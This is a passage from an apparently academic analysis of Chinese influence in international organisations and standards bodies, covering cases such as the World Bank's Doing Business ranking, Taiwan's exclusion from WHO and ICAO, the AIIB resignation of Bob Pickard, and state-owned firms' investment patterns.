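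The IETF replied that existing protocols could evolve to meet the needs Huawei described. American and European governments also objected, and by the end of 2020 the proposal had failed to win consensus in the ITU's study groups. The ITU never adopted it, though some of its ideas reappeared under other names.

The ministry's sponsorship makes state involvement clearer here than in the polar-code case, and the proposal suited Beijing's long-standing wish for governments to have more say over the internet. Huawei also had a commercial motive as a large maker of network equipment. Wouters, in *Corporations and the making of public standards in international law*, describes a push made through China's technology companies. Delay was a real problem, but the sponsors hadn't shown that solving it required a new protocol.

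### Whether chairs and attendance change the outcome

American officials have warned that Chinese chairs could steer standards to favour their own companies. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, tested whether a company can get its employees into these positions in the first place. They collected 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF, covering 43,209 people, and looked at who became a working-group chair.

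Experience and expertise mattered most for winning leadership posts in both bodies. Working for a leading company also helped at the IETF but had no significant effect at 3GPP. This is surprising, because 3GPP members openly represent their employers, while IETF participants are supposed to speak for themselves. Qualcomm and Intel are among the sponsors of the research centre behind the study, but a finding that 3GPP chairs mostly win their posts on merit doesn't obviously serve Huawei's rivals.

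A company can gain chair positions by hiring experienced people. In their later work, Baron and Kanevskaia found that Huawei had recruited far more people with standards experience than any other company. They also found that Chinese participants made up a smaller share of chairs than of attendees at 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group. SESEC reported that China's share of chairs and vice-chairs at 3GPP rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 36 percent in 2021. The two findings are compatible because SESEC includes vice-chairs and China's share of attendance was also rising.

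In a doctoral thesis, Passalacqua compared the countries that shaped 3G, 4G and 5G and found that they succeeded most reliably when they combined strong innovation, a large economy and a domestic system that helps government and industry work together. China ranked first among countries in an analysis that scored each change request for a recent version of 5G by its technical importance, which suggests that Chinese companies' lead isn't due only to the number of requests they submit.

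None of these studies tests whether a Chinese chair changes which standards pass. A researcher could use 3GPP's documents, which are free to download, to compare how often the same working group approves Huawei's proposals before, during and after a Huawei employee's term as chair. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that Huawei seeks the chair when its best proposals are ready.

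### AI standards in 2025 and 2026

ISO and IEC write most of their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how organisations should manage the AI systems they develop or use. The United States holds the subcommittee's secretariat, but its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei when he took the post. China's share of the leadership therefore depends on whether one counts by secretariat or by employer. Laura Lindsay of Microsoft is due to chair SC 42's parent committee from 2027 to 2029.

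China has more control in neighbouring fields. It holds the secretariat for brain-computer interfaces, where it is leading work on terminology and data formats. In 2025 ISO's committee on language and terminology approved a project, led by the Chinese appliance maker Haier, on how developers of software and smart products should define shared concepts. The committee plans to work with SC 42 on the project. *中国家电业再主导一项ISO国际标准立项* (古, 2025) presents the project as support for the basic standards of AI, but this is premature because ISO had approved only the start of the work.

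Huawei employees have chaired the ITU study group that covered AI in multimedia and several temporary ITU groups on AI. Since many companies ignore ITU-T standards, these posts may matter mainly in countries that rely on the ITU. WAICO, whose functions include aligning its members' technical standards, could give China another way to reach those countries.

Companies can also set AI standards outside these bodies. In 2024, the American company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a method of connecting AI models to outside tools, and it spread through the industry because developers found it useful.

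### Industrial competition or state strategy

Sun Zhenmin (2025), a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that Western scholars interpret China's behaviour on the assumption that it wants to overturn the existing standards order. In his account, China changed its own system to fit the international one from 1978 to 2000. It then sought more influence over international rules, and since 2017 it has tried to open the two systems to each other. He points out that the early industrial countries never had to catch up, because they built the system. British electrical engineers did most of the design work for the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 1906.

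Barrett's data show that China's growing role in ISO and IEC broadly matches its growing output of patents and scientific papers, while European countries hold more posts than their output would predict. He finds no sign so far that anyone has captured these bodies. Western governments have also published standards strategies that mention their own values and industries, though most leave the work of developing standards to private companies.

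People in the industry seem less alarmed than politicians. In 2021 the US government asked for evidence of Chinese influence. Sheehan and Feldgoise examined the replies of 15 American private-sector organisations, most of them industry associations. One described a case of undue influence, and two others said such influence existed. Some may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or a clumsy response from Washington.

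The strongest evidence for a state strategy is how China organises its participation. A government agency represents China in ISO and IEC, officials set targets and pay for proposals, and about 870 domestic committees follow the work of international ones. The American think tank ITIF (2021) relays an accusation that Chinese representatives vote as a bloc because they expect punishment if they don't. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings had been under orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. European practitioners told Clingendael that Chinese participants align their votes, which the rules forbid.

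China also promotes its standards directly to other governments. It has signed 65 standards agreements with 48 Belt and Road countries, according to SESEC, and Chinese companies used Chinese standards for the Jakarta–Bandung railway in Indonesia. Clingendael argues that such ties make countries dependent on Chinese technology and more likely to support China in international votes. Chinese experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise that the agreements have "no substance", and the two found hardly any documented cases of lock-in apart from a few railways.

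The most informative cases are those where a Chinese company's interests conflict with those of Huawei or the government. Ordinary competitors would split, as Lenovo and Huawei did in Lisbon, while firms under state direction would vote together even when it hurt them, the pattern the Wall Street Journal described. So few ballots are public that nobody can say how common each pattern is. On present evidence, the state pays for participation and sometimes enforces unity, but companies decide most of what they propose.

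State backing has not helped China much in winning votes. It lost on WAPI and New IP, the two proposals in which its government was most openly involved, and both would have replaced something that already worked. Huawei won half of what it wanted on polar codes with a good technical case, and the surveillance standards passed in a forum that many Western companies had stopped taking seriously. Four famous cases are not a fair sample, but the pattern fits Stone's prediction that influence needs officials with discretion. In a standards body, China would have to persuade competing engineers and then the manufacturers.

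China has an easier way to benefit from the ITU, because it controls access to its own market. Sheehan and Feldgoise warn that it can get a domestic standard approved by ITU-T, then require it at home as an "international" standard, putting foreign companies at a disadvantage without breaking the letter of WTO rules. This can work even if no one else adopts the standard.

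## Reported cases of pressure when China's interests were at stake

Stone expects a leading state to override normal procedure mostly in crises, so averages over hundreds of loans or projects could miss the interventions that matter most. Individual disputes in which China cared about the outcome are a better place to look for them. Some of these disputes involve a government's authority over its own citizens who work for an international organisation, which is not one of Stone's three kinds of power.

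| Case | Main power involved | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council vote on Xinjiang, 2022 | Formal votes | Recorded vote |
| Taiwan's exclusion from WHO and ICAO meetings | Informal approaches to executives, backed by a majority | Public record, leaked memo |
| The World Bank's Doing Business ranking, 2017 | Informal approaches to executives, possibly structural power | Outside investigation |
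| Detention of Interpol's president, 2018 | Authority over nationals | Chinese official announcements |
| Bob Pickard's resignation from the AIIB, 2023 | Alleged authority over nationals | One witness's testimony |

### The vote on Xinjiang

From 2017, the Chinese authorities held large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups in camps in Xinjiang, in north-west China. On 31 August 2022, minutes before her term ended, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, published an assessment that found serious abuses and possible crimes against humanity. China rejected the assessment as disinformation and described the camps as training centres for preventing terrorism.

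China had first tried to stop publication. In July Reuters reported that Chinese diplomats were circulating a letter among other missions in Geneva that urged Bachelet not to release the assessment. She confirmed in August that about 40 states had signed such a letter. The previous December, her office had promised the assessment "in weeks", so the pressure may have delayed it by months. But Bachelet also had her own reason to wait, because she was negotiating a visit to China, which took place in May 2022. She could decide alone whether to publish, and China's informal pressure on her failed to keep the assessment secret.

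China did better in the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected members. On 6 October 2022 the Council voted on a motion from the United States and its allies to debate the assessment. The motion would not have condemned China or started an investigation. Seventeen members voted for it, 19 voted against and 11 abstained.

China had only one vote and needed other governments to help defeat the motion. Of the 13 African members, eight voted no, four abstained and only Somalia voted yes. Muslim-majority Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar also voted no. The motion would have passed if two opponents had switched sides or three abstainers had supported it.

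Western diplomats told reporters that China had lobbied hard, and some mentioned African debts to Chinese lenders. China's ambassador, Chen Xu, argued that any developing country could be the next target. Many governments sincerely dislike this kind of scrutiny, which is the best explanation for their no votes other than Chinese pressure.

A vote the next day helps to test that explanation. The same Council voted 17 to 6, with 24 abstentions, to create a post to monitor human rights in Russia. If the 19 governments that protected China had been acting on a general principle, they should have opposed this motion too, especially as monitoring is a harsher measure than a debate, but at least 13 of them didn't. Russia was much harder to defend, though, because it had invaded Ukraine that February. The comparison suggests that many governments were favouring China in particular, but they could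 have done so out of fear, gratitude or the hope of a future loan.

### Keeping Taiwan out of WHO and ICAO

Taiwan is one of the issues that matter most to Beijing. The General Assembly's 1971 resolution on China's seat expelled the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan at the time, but doesn't name Taiwan. China and its supporters say it settled Taiwan's status, while the United States and several of its allies say it settled only who represents China.

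From 2009 to 2016 Taiwan attended WHO's annual assembly as an observer, under the name "Chinese Taipei", at the invitation of WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan. For most of this period Taiwan's president was Ma Ying-jeou, who was on good terms with Beijing. In May 2016 Tsai Ing-wen took office and declined to endorse Beijing's position that Taiwan and the mainland belong to one China. Chan sent no invitation in 2017, and her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, hasn't resumed the invitations. Taiwan's diplomatic allies have repeatedly proposed putting its participation on the assembly's agenda, but members have rejected the proposals.

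Beijing says Tsai's party destroyed the political basis for Taiwan's attendance, and that Taiwanese experts can still join technical meetings. WHO's principal legal officer said in 2020 that a director-general can invite Taiwan only when the member states clearly support it. Most governments recognise Beijing, and in 2004 the assembly rejected observer status for Taiwan by 133 votes to 25. The strongest argument against the claim of secret pressure is that a secretariat is doing its job when it follows its members' evident wishes.

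But the resolution, the rules and the director-general were the same in 2017 as in 2015. The relationship between Taipei and Beijing had changed. The invitations had evidently depended on China's consent, although no WHO rule gives China a veto over observers.

In 2005 WHO signed a confidential memorandum with China that set conditions for its contacts with Taiwan. In a leaked internal memo from September 2010, which a Taiwanese legislator made public the next year, WHO instructed its staff to refer to Taiwan as a province of China. Beijing was then allowing Taiwan to attend WHO's assembly under an agreed name, so it had limited its own concession.

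ICAO, the aviation agency, followed a similar path. Taiwan, which manages a busy block of airspace, attended ICAO's assembly in 2013 as a guest of the council's president, with Beijing's agreement. ICAO did not invite it to the next assembly, in 2016. By then Liu Fang of China was secretary-general, and many observers blamed her. Her appointment and Tsai's election came within a year of each other, so it is impossible to separate their effects using this case alone. But a Colombian replaced Liu in 2021, and Taiwan was still absent from the assemblies of 2022 and 2025, which suggests that Liu's nationality was not the main reason.

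ICAO staff may have gone further than the members required while Liu was there. In January 2020, as a new coronavirus spread from China, the agency blocked several researchers and journalists on Twitter who had criticised Taiwan's exclusion. ICAO said it was keeping offensive and irrelevant material off its page. Nobody has shown that Liu or Beijing ordered the blocking, and nervous press staff could have done it on their own.

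### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The best-documented case concerns China's place in the World Bank's annual Doing Business ranking, which mattered much less to China than Taiwan does. The Doing Business report compared the rules facing local firms in 190 economies, and governments watched their rankings closely. In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had altered the data in two editions.

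Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reconstructed events almost day by day in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They collected about five million documents, reviewed the 80,000 most likely to matter and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report. From May 2017 senior Chinese officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that the ranking didn't reflect their reforms. Kim replied that the method might need updating but encouraged them to concentrate on further reforms. He said he gave the same answer to every government that complained. The complaints became more frequent in the autumn. On 14 October a senior Chinese official dined with Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, and told her she was responsible for making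 sure the report acknowledged China's reforms.

By then the ranking team had China in 85th place. China's own score had improved, but its neighbours in the ranking had improved more. The next two weeks went as follows:

- **16 October.** A manager approved the report, with China 85th, and authorised its submission to the printer.
- **17 October.** Kim's aides met the team's leaders, who said the Chinese data were accurate. The aides told them to see what would happen if they counted Hong Kong's data as part of China's.
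- **18 October.** The answer was 70th place. Georgieva took over the same day and ruled out the Hong Kong option for political reasons. She asked for another simulation, using the better score of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two.
- **19 October.** The senior director for research told her this wouldn't work, because it would raise other countries too, and suggested publishing the real numbers. Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva who had helped found the report, then worked with the team's leaders on changes to China's data alone.
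- **31 October.** The Bank published the report with China in 78th place, exactly where it had been the year before.

The team's leaders looked for data points that they could reasonably question and change with the least damage elsewhere. They chose three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and taxes. One involved a law on secured loans that experts disagreed about. Because the law was unique to China, scoring it more favorably affected no other country's score. Together, the three changes raised China's score by nearly a point.

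The Bank's managers had a motive to accommodate China because they were negotiating an increase in the Bank's capital, and China was among the countries worried about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. The senior director recalled Georgieva thanking him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the talks.

Georgieva, who became head of the IMF in 2019, denied wrongdoing. Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation* quotes her as disagreeing "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. Shanta Devarajan, the senior director, later said publicly that Georgieva had never pressed him to change data. The IMF's Executive Board heard both sides in October 2021, found that the evidence didn't conclusively show she had played an improper role, and kept her in office. Kim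 suggested to the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction. Djankov said he had no part in revising the report and had been in London for most of the period, but emails and the Bank's door records contradicted him.

Machen and colleagues write that their review does not imply any inappropriate conduct by Chinese officials, since many governments took a legitimate interest in their rankings. There is strong evidence that managers changed the data to please China, but no sign that anyone in Beijing asked them to falsify it. At one point Bank staff approached China's representative on the board to ask how his government would take a lower ranking, and he said it would not be pleased.

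China held under 5 percent of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm, too few to block the capital increase, so formal power can't explain the managers' anxiety. Structural power might explain it, because the AIIB had opened the year before and China needed the World Bank less than it once had, but nothing in the investigators' account shows that the managers had the AIIB in mind. They could simply have wanted the goodwill of a large shareholder during a hard negotiation.

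Another reading is that the case is better evidence of a poorly protected ranking than of Chinese influence, because the ranking could be altered for any government the Bank wanted to please. The investigators found that staff also altered the 2020 edition in favour of Saudi Arabia, which had bought advisory services from the Bank. The same edition omitted reforms in Azerbaijan because Djankov distrusted its government. China had no part in either change.

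The case also fits poorly with Stone's prediction about crises, since a drop of seven places is embarrassing but hardly threatens a vital interest. The theory can still account for it if the managers saw very little risk in changing the data, because a leading state could then get an override for something minor. Many of the rules on how to handle the data were unwritten, a few people could change the numbers, and most outsiders would have seen nothing odd about 78th place.

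World Bank staff reported the data irregularities in Doing Business in June 2020. The Bank's board authorised the release of the investigation's findings on 16 September 2021, according to the World Bank's *Statement on release of investigation into data irregularities* (2021), and the Bank discontinued Doing Business.

### The detention of Interpol's president

Interpol helps police forces share information and circulates alerts for wanted people. In November 2016 its members elected Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister of public security, as president. The president works part-time and chairs the executive committee, while a secretary-general runs the organisation from Lyon.

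Meng flew to China in late September 2018 and disappeared. His wife, Grace Meng, reported him missing and said his last message to her was a picture of a knife. Interpol asked China for an explanation. On 7 October, China's anti-corruption agency announced that it was investigating Meng, and Interpol received his resignation, effective immediately, the same day. The secretary-general, Jürgen Stock, said Interpol's rules required him to accept it.

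In 2019 Meng pleaded guilty to taking bribes of more than 14 million yuan, about $2 million, and in January 2020 a court in Tianjin sentenced him to 13 and a half years in prison. His wife calls the charges political.

A domestic purge is the most plausible explanation for Meng's arrest. He had risen in the police under Zhou Yongkang, a former security chief whom Xi's government had jailed for corruption, and the ministry linked the two men when it announced the investigation. The arrest also embarrassed China and lost it a post it had worked to win. If Beijing had wanted only to steer Interpol, it could have left a loyal president in office.

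Some commentators have wondered whether Meng's work at Interpol had displeased his superiors. In February 2018 Interpol cancelled an alert that China had obtained for Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist in Germany. When the Communist Party expelled Meng in March 2019, its disciplinary body accused him of refusing to carry out decisions of the party leadership, without specifying which. That accusation is the only official hint of a political offence, and no public evidence connects it to Interpol.

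Meng's case shows that the head of an international organisation can remain fully subject to party discipline, and that the organisation may learn of disciplinary action only after it has been taken. Any Chinese national in a similar job will have noticed, and this could influence their conduct without anyone issuing an instruction. However, nobody has traced another official's decision to fear of similar treatment.

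### Bob Pickard and the AIIB

Pickard, a Canadian, had run the AIIB's communications for 15 months when he resigned on 12 June 2023. He said publicly that Communist Party members dominated the bank. Zhuang's *Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank says it found no evidence* reports that he told reporters he had left China in a hurry, with the "two Michaels" in mind. The two Michaels were Canadians whom China imprisoned from 2018 to 2021, after Canada arrested a Huawei executive.

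He later told a Canadian House of Commons committee that membership gave Canada nothing "of tangible value", according to the transcript. The Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, summarises his more specific claims. He said about 40 percent of the staff were Chinese nationals, many with party ties, and that party members held many of the most powerful jobs. He said his own assistant had secretly reported to senior party officials on his dealings with journalists. He also described internal talks about letting Russian firms bid for contracts despite sanctions, and said he was told to keep those talks confidential.

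The bank called his claims baseless. Its board set up a group of directors to receive the results of an internal review, according to the AIIB's *Public Statement* (2023). The bank's general counsel, Alberto Ninio, led the review from 15 to 26 June, and he and his colleagues read documents and interviewed more than 30 people. In its July summary, the AIIB (2023) reported no evidence of undue influence on decisions by the board or management, but it recommended better handling of staff grievances and stricter screening of candidates for senior jobs.

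Marszalek (2023) reports that the review blamed Pickard's "managerial shortcomings and interpersonal conflicts" for the trouble. Pickard answered that the conflicts were with party members whose influence he had challenged. He also objected, fairly, that no outside lawyer had taken part. Twelve days is a short time for such an inquiry, and a bank's own lawyer is poorly placed to clear its management. The World Bank, by contrast, gave the law firm WilmerHale sole discretion over its investigation.

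Pickard's own evidence is thin too. When MPs asked for proof, he said he was an eyewitness and that taking documents would have put him in serious danger. This is believable, but it leaves his word against the bank's. A large number of party members in a Beijing bank is unsurprising, since the party has around 100 million members and almost anyone who has held a senior post in a Chinese ministry belongs to it. His claim about the assistant is more serious because, if true, it means the party was collecting information on an international official through a junior employee. His main complaints were about who held power and who reported to whom. As communications chief, he probably knew less about how the bank chose its loans. Studies of AIIB lending don't settle the matter either, since they disagree about whether countries friendly with China do better.

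Canada held only about 1 percent of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), but it reacted within days. On 14 June the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, halted all government-led activity at the bank and ordered a review. The Chinese embassy in Ottawa called the claim of Communist Party control "nothing but a lie", according to *Canada freezes ties with China-led AIIB, probes allegations of Communist domination*. In December, after talks with Australia, Germany, Sweden and Britain, Freeland widened the review to cover project selection, forced labour and the bank's working culture. Her statement, *Canada consulting with international partners* (Department of Finance Canada, 2023), said Canada's participation would remain "indefinitely suspended".

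Canada has never published its findings. The Western Standard reports that officials blacked out key parts of a 2025 briefing for François-Philippe Champagne, a later finance minister. Canada has also kept its shares, worth about $159 million. It had committed to buy nearly $1 billion in shares, but members pay in only a fifth of their commitment, so Canada had already bought most of the shares that required cash.

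In October 2026 the review was still open and Canada's participation still frozen, according to China Money Network's *Canada Stalls on Rejoining China-Led Bank Amid Diplomatic Tensions* (2026), although relations between the two governments had improved a good deal. Prime Minister Mark Carney and Xi launched a partnership in January 2026 and agreed on further tariff cuts at a meeting in Shenzhen on 17 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney advances Canada’s strategic partnership with China* (2026). Before the meeting, Jeff Mahon, a former Canadian official, told reporters that Beijing could count Canada's return to the bank as a win, so Ottawa should get something for it.

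Mahon treats Canada's absence as a bargaining chip. Members other than the leading state can have structural power too, because a rich country that doesn't borrow from the AIIB loses little by staying away, while the bank loses some of its standing as a multilateral lender. Domestic politics may explain the original freeze just as well. The opposition Conservatives had long wanted Canada out, and relations with China had been poor for years before Pickard resigned. Few governments seem to have shared Canada's alarm, since the bank had 106 members when he left and has 110 now.

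### Why exposed cases can't show how often pressure happens

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a channel of influence exists, and the WilmerHale investigation provides one. It found that World Bank managers altered a ranking to keep China happy, and it explains how they did so, down to the choice of data points. The evidence for Pickard's allegations is far weaker. It shows only that someone who could see part of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank believed the Chinese Communist Party was interfering there.

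We can't tell from the reported cases how often such pressure occurs, because successful quiet influence leaves no public record. Suppose that five cases have come to light. The total would be about ten if half of all cases become public, and about 250 if one in fifty does. Reading the five cases more closely won't reveal which total is right.

The Doing Business case almost stayed hidden. Staff waited more than two and a half years to report what had happened, and team members raised their concerns with management only after Djankov, whom most of them feared, had left. The Bank wipes employees' phones when they leave or upgrade, so some of the evidence was gone by the time the lawyers arrived. An official who drops an item from a draft agenda after a friendly call leaves much less evidence than a ranking team that exchanges hundreds of emails.

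Failed pressure is also easier to discover than successful pressure. China's letter to Bachelet became public partly because China needed other governments to sign it, and any of them could leak it. If asking her privately had been enough, China would not have needed the letter. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy attempts relative to effective ones, which could make China look more heavy-handed and less successful than it is.

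Reporting is also biased in the other direction, because Western governments and journalists look hard for Chinese interference and are less likely to investigate a French or Japanese official who does his government a favour. A list of Chinese cases with no matching list for other powers can't show that China interferes more than they do.

These five disputes are also very weak evidence about ordinary business, because they became known through allegations of pressure or a public clash. To test Stone's prediction properly, a researcher would have to list the disputes that mattered to Beijing, for example from its diplomatic protests, before knowing how they ended. The researcher would then have to record every outcome, including those where China lost or did nothing, and compare them with a list of routine decisions. Stone had enough access to the IMF to do something similar, but no outsider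 has had comparable access to the AIIB.

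## Whether a theory built on the United States fits China

Stone stated his theory for leading states in general. He expects heavy informal influence when power is very unequal and interests are volatile. Once several members can manipulate the agenda, he expects close cooperation to stall unless they adopt more transparent and legalistic rules. His example is European integration, which was stuck at a low level for years until the leading states accepted the more formal arrangements of 1986 and 1991.

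Neither condition has anything to do with democracy, and scholars have already applied the theory to Russia. In a journal issue edited by Stone, Obydenkova and Libman examined the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of mostly undemocratic former Soviet republics. Its members decide which agreements to sign by weighing the need to appease Russia against the risk of becoming too entangled with it, and their decisions depend on what alternatives they have. This is close to what Stone would predict, but China is far richer than Russia and works in organisations with many more members.

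### Three views of how China will behave

On the outside-options view, China will act as the United States did once it has comparable alternatives. Kastner, Pearson and Rector argue that an emerging power invests in an organisation when its alternatives are poor and free-rides when they are good, regardless of its disposition. *Outside Options and Informal Governance in International Organizations by Major Powers*, by Chinese scholars, adds that the other members must lack good alternatives of their own. Its cases include Japan in the Asian Development Bank and the United States in the energy and migration agencies. A study applying the same argument to the AIIB found that China did not meet the condition in the bank's early years and showed no influence beyond the formal rules.

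According to the personnel view, China depends more than the United States did on formal control and on its own nationals. The United States had G-7 allies who deferred to it and decades-old contacts inside secretariats. China has few allies and its nationals came late to most of these organisations, so it has to place its own officials where decisions are made. No single author makes this whole argument, but several make parts of it. Foot and Haug find that UN staff run many Western trust funds fairly independently, while Chinese diplomats and Chinese UN staff closely control China's.

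Chinese leaders are open about wanting more people in these jobs. Xi told a Politburo study session in 2016 that China needed a pool of talent to project its presence in rule-making and agenda-setting, according to China Policy's *sending talent to the UN*.

On the legitimacy view, China needs the goodwill of developing countries, so it can't override them as freely as Stone's theory allows. China presents itself as one of them and as an opponent of hegemony. You Jia of Beijing Foreign Studies University, quoted by China Policy, wants Chinese staff to promote values that suit developing countries and restrain "existing hegemonic behaviour". China therefore has more to lose than the United States if it is caught bullying a poor country. Foot and Haug instead see this goodwill as a source of power that China can use together with its permanent Security Council seat.

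### Where the views part

In Stone's model, the leading state is a single actor with one set of interests. This is doubtful for China, whose ministries, provinces and state firms often pursue their own aims abroad. In the hypothetical organisation described earlier, the other members left if crises made up more than about 15 percent of decisions. Suppose that three Chinese ministries each regard 6 percent of decisions as vital and don't coordinate. The other members could tolerate any one ministry, but the three together would override about 17 percent of decisions (1 − 0.94³), and the other members would leave. The United States has the same problem to some extent, since its Treasury, State Department and Congress often disagree.

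The personnel view and the outside-options view differ most over deference. Deference in Stone's sense requires only that the matter be unimportant to the other members, not that they be allies. There is some evidence that China has friends who can help it. In a draft paper, *Mapping China's Influence at the United Nations*, Lam and Fung (2021) report that countries that vote with China in the General Assembly gain more UN leadership posts. They also report that UN reports use more distinctively Chinese terms when people from those countries are in charge. But officials from developing countries may use such terms because they agree with them.

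ISHR's *China and the UN Economic and Social Council* (2021), a briefing by a human rights group, suggests that Beijing also helps nationals of friendly countries win posts. Its main example is Tedros of Ethiopia, whom China supported to head the WHO in 2017. But he won the final round by 133 votes to 50, so he would probably have won without China's help.

China's own network inside the UN is growing. The US House Select Committee's *Inside China's Strategy to Reshape the United Nations* counts 579 Chinese employees in 2005 and 1,664 in 2023, an increase of 187 percent. Total UN personnel grew by 131 percent, so the Chinese share rose by only about a quarter (2.87 ÷ 2.31 ≈ 1.24).

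One finding from the same committee, which is openly hostile to Beijing, supports the idea that China prefers formal control. China gives little core funding to the UN, but in 2024 it gave $27.49 million to the International Fund for Agricultural Development, almost eight times what it gave UNDP. Votes in the fund depend partly on contributions. China also had another motive, since over the years it has borrowed about $3.50 from the fund for every dollar it has paid in.

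China would find it harder to make a credible threat to leave than the outside-options view might suggest. The AIIB gives it an alternative to the World Bank, but nothing could replace its permanent seat and veto at the UN. A state can also threaten a partial exit by withholding money. The Select Committee says observers thought China had deliberately delayed its dues in 2023 after failing to block funding for human rights investigations. The timing lends some support to that view, but China often pays late, and the United States has owed the UN much more.

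The views also differ on how much it harms a state when others discover its manipulation. The Chinese government controls its press, so bad publicity at home restrains it much less than it would a democracy. The legitimacy view relies on the reaction abroad, especially in developing countries.

### Wu Hongbo's television remarks

Wu Hongbo's actions as the UN's under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, which he later described on Chinese television, are a good test of that drawback. On 26 April 2017, while Wu held that post, the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa was attending a forum on indigenous issues at UN headquarters in New York. Isa had full accreditation, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Rights Abuses Infect UN* (2017), but UN security officers stopped him in a hallway and made him leave.

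After leaving the UN, Wu said on television that he had used his authority to have Isa expelled, according to UNPO's *Former High-Ranking UN Official represented Chinese state interests at UN* (2019). UNPO, a campaign group of which Isa was vice-president, dates the broadcast to April 2019, while ISHR dates Wu's remarks to 2018. The Select Committee quotes Wu as saying "we have to strongly defend the motherland's interests".

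Wu's account is unusually good evidence, because he was admitting to a breach of UN rules and the expulsion did happen. He may have exaggerated his role to please a Chinese audience, and nobody has shown that Beijing ordered him to act. If he acted from conviction, China got what it wanted without having to approach anyone.

The admission seems to have done China little harm. American and German diplomats helped Isa get into the forum in 2018, but that was before most people knew what Wu had done. In 2022 the Secretary-General gave Wu's old job to another Chinese diplomat, Li Junhua. This counts somewhat against the legitimacy view, although few developing countries cared much about Isa, and exposure might hurt China more if the victim were a developing country.

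### What the party-state adds

Some scholars expect China's political system to make it a different kind of leader. Lim and Ikenberry, in *China and the logic of illiberal hegemony*, emphasise that China is an illiberal power rising in an order that a liberal power shaped. *China and the Limits of Hypothetical Hegemony* welcomes their interest in how a Chinese-led order would work but is more critical of other parts of their argument. Whether Stone's theory fits China depends on whether the system gives Beijing tools that other leading states lack.

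The Communist Party's authority over its members is one candidate. The party's constitution makes each member subordinate to the party organisation, so a member with a UN job has a duty that can conflict with the Charter's ban on taking outside instructions. Meng's arrest showed that the party can punish a member who fails in their duty to it. Qu, the head of the FAO, joined the party in 1986, according to the Select Committee.

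Party membership alone doesn't show that an official takes orders. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also records "United Front" connections, which are links to groups the party uses to cultivate supporters, but such a link can be little more than an honorary seat. The party's rewards are also less reliable than its punishments. Guan Zhaoyu of Renmin University complains that Chinese nationals struggle to resume their careers at home after working for the UN, which puts many off applying.

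Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and makes no exception for employees of international organisations. Chinese officials reply that the law also protects individual rights and doesn't require anyone to break foreign laws. The law probably changed little for senior officials who were already party members. It matters more for junior employees outside the party, who would find it harder to refuse a request for documents. There is no public case of the authorities using it on a UN employee.

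### State firms and foreign policy

Chinese state-owned companies give Beijing another way to reward or punish governments. Stone, Wang and Yu (2022), in *Chinese Power and the State-Owned Enterprise*, tested whether these companies' foreign investments follow official policy. They recorded whether each of about 19,000 Chinese firms invested in each of 150 countries in each year from 2000 to 2013. The average chance that a firm invested in a given country in a given year was about 4.4 in 10,000.

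The study compared about 640 firms under central government control with all the others. The centrally controlled firms mostly work in strategic industries such as power, aviation and telecommunications. The table converts the estimates in the study's appendix into changes in the chance of an investment, expressed per 10,000.

| Change in the host country | Central firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
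| On China's official list of places to invest | +16.9 | +2.8 |
| Visit by China's president or premier the year before | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| Recognises Taiwan | −4.6 | +3.2 |
| Its leaders met the Dalai Lama the year before | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Votes with China at the UN 10 percentage points more often | +3.6 | +1.6 |
| Holds a temporary Security Council seat | +2.6 | +1.2 |

Central firms followed policy more closely than the other group on every measure, though the difference for Security Council members is only marginally significant. Stone and his co-authors conclude that China uses prominent state-owned firms to promote its foreign policy. The gap between the two groups is better evidence for this than either group's results alone, because anything that made a country more attractive to all investors should have affected both groups.

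Other explanations could account for part of the gap. Officials may have put a country on the list because central firms were already planning to invest there. Central firms also have their own reasons to invest after a state visit, since power stations and telephone networks need the host government's approval.

The results are less precise than one would expect from 40 million observations, because the political measures vary only by country and year, which gives 2,100 combinations. The Dalai Lama result depends on 50 of these combinations, and the Taiwan result depends on the few countries that switched recognition. Security Council seats had no detectable effect in Africa, where their allocation is arguably closest to random.

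Ownership seems to matter less than central control. Firms that the state owned outright, at any level of government, responded less to the official list than central firms did, and state visits had no detectable effect on them. Chen similarly found state-owned banks less responsive to politics than government agencies. Milhaupt and Zheng argue more generally, in *Beyond Ownership*, that the Chinese state has less control over state firms, and more over private ones, than ownership suggests. Beijing may have tightened its hold after 2013, when the data end, because Zeng (2026), in *From Party Policy to Law*, describes how the party's role in running state firms has become part of the law.

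Duanmu and Urdinez, in *The Dissuasive Effect of US Political Influence on Chinese FDI*, found that state-controlled firms invest less in countries where the United States has strong political influence. This could be strategy, or caution about governments that might cancel a deal under American pressure. Neither study examines decisions inside an international organisation. They show that Beijing can direct some firms well enough to offer a government something outside the organisation that could win its vote or compensate it for an override.

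### American loyalty checks on UN staff

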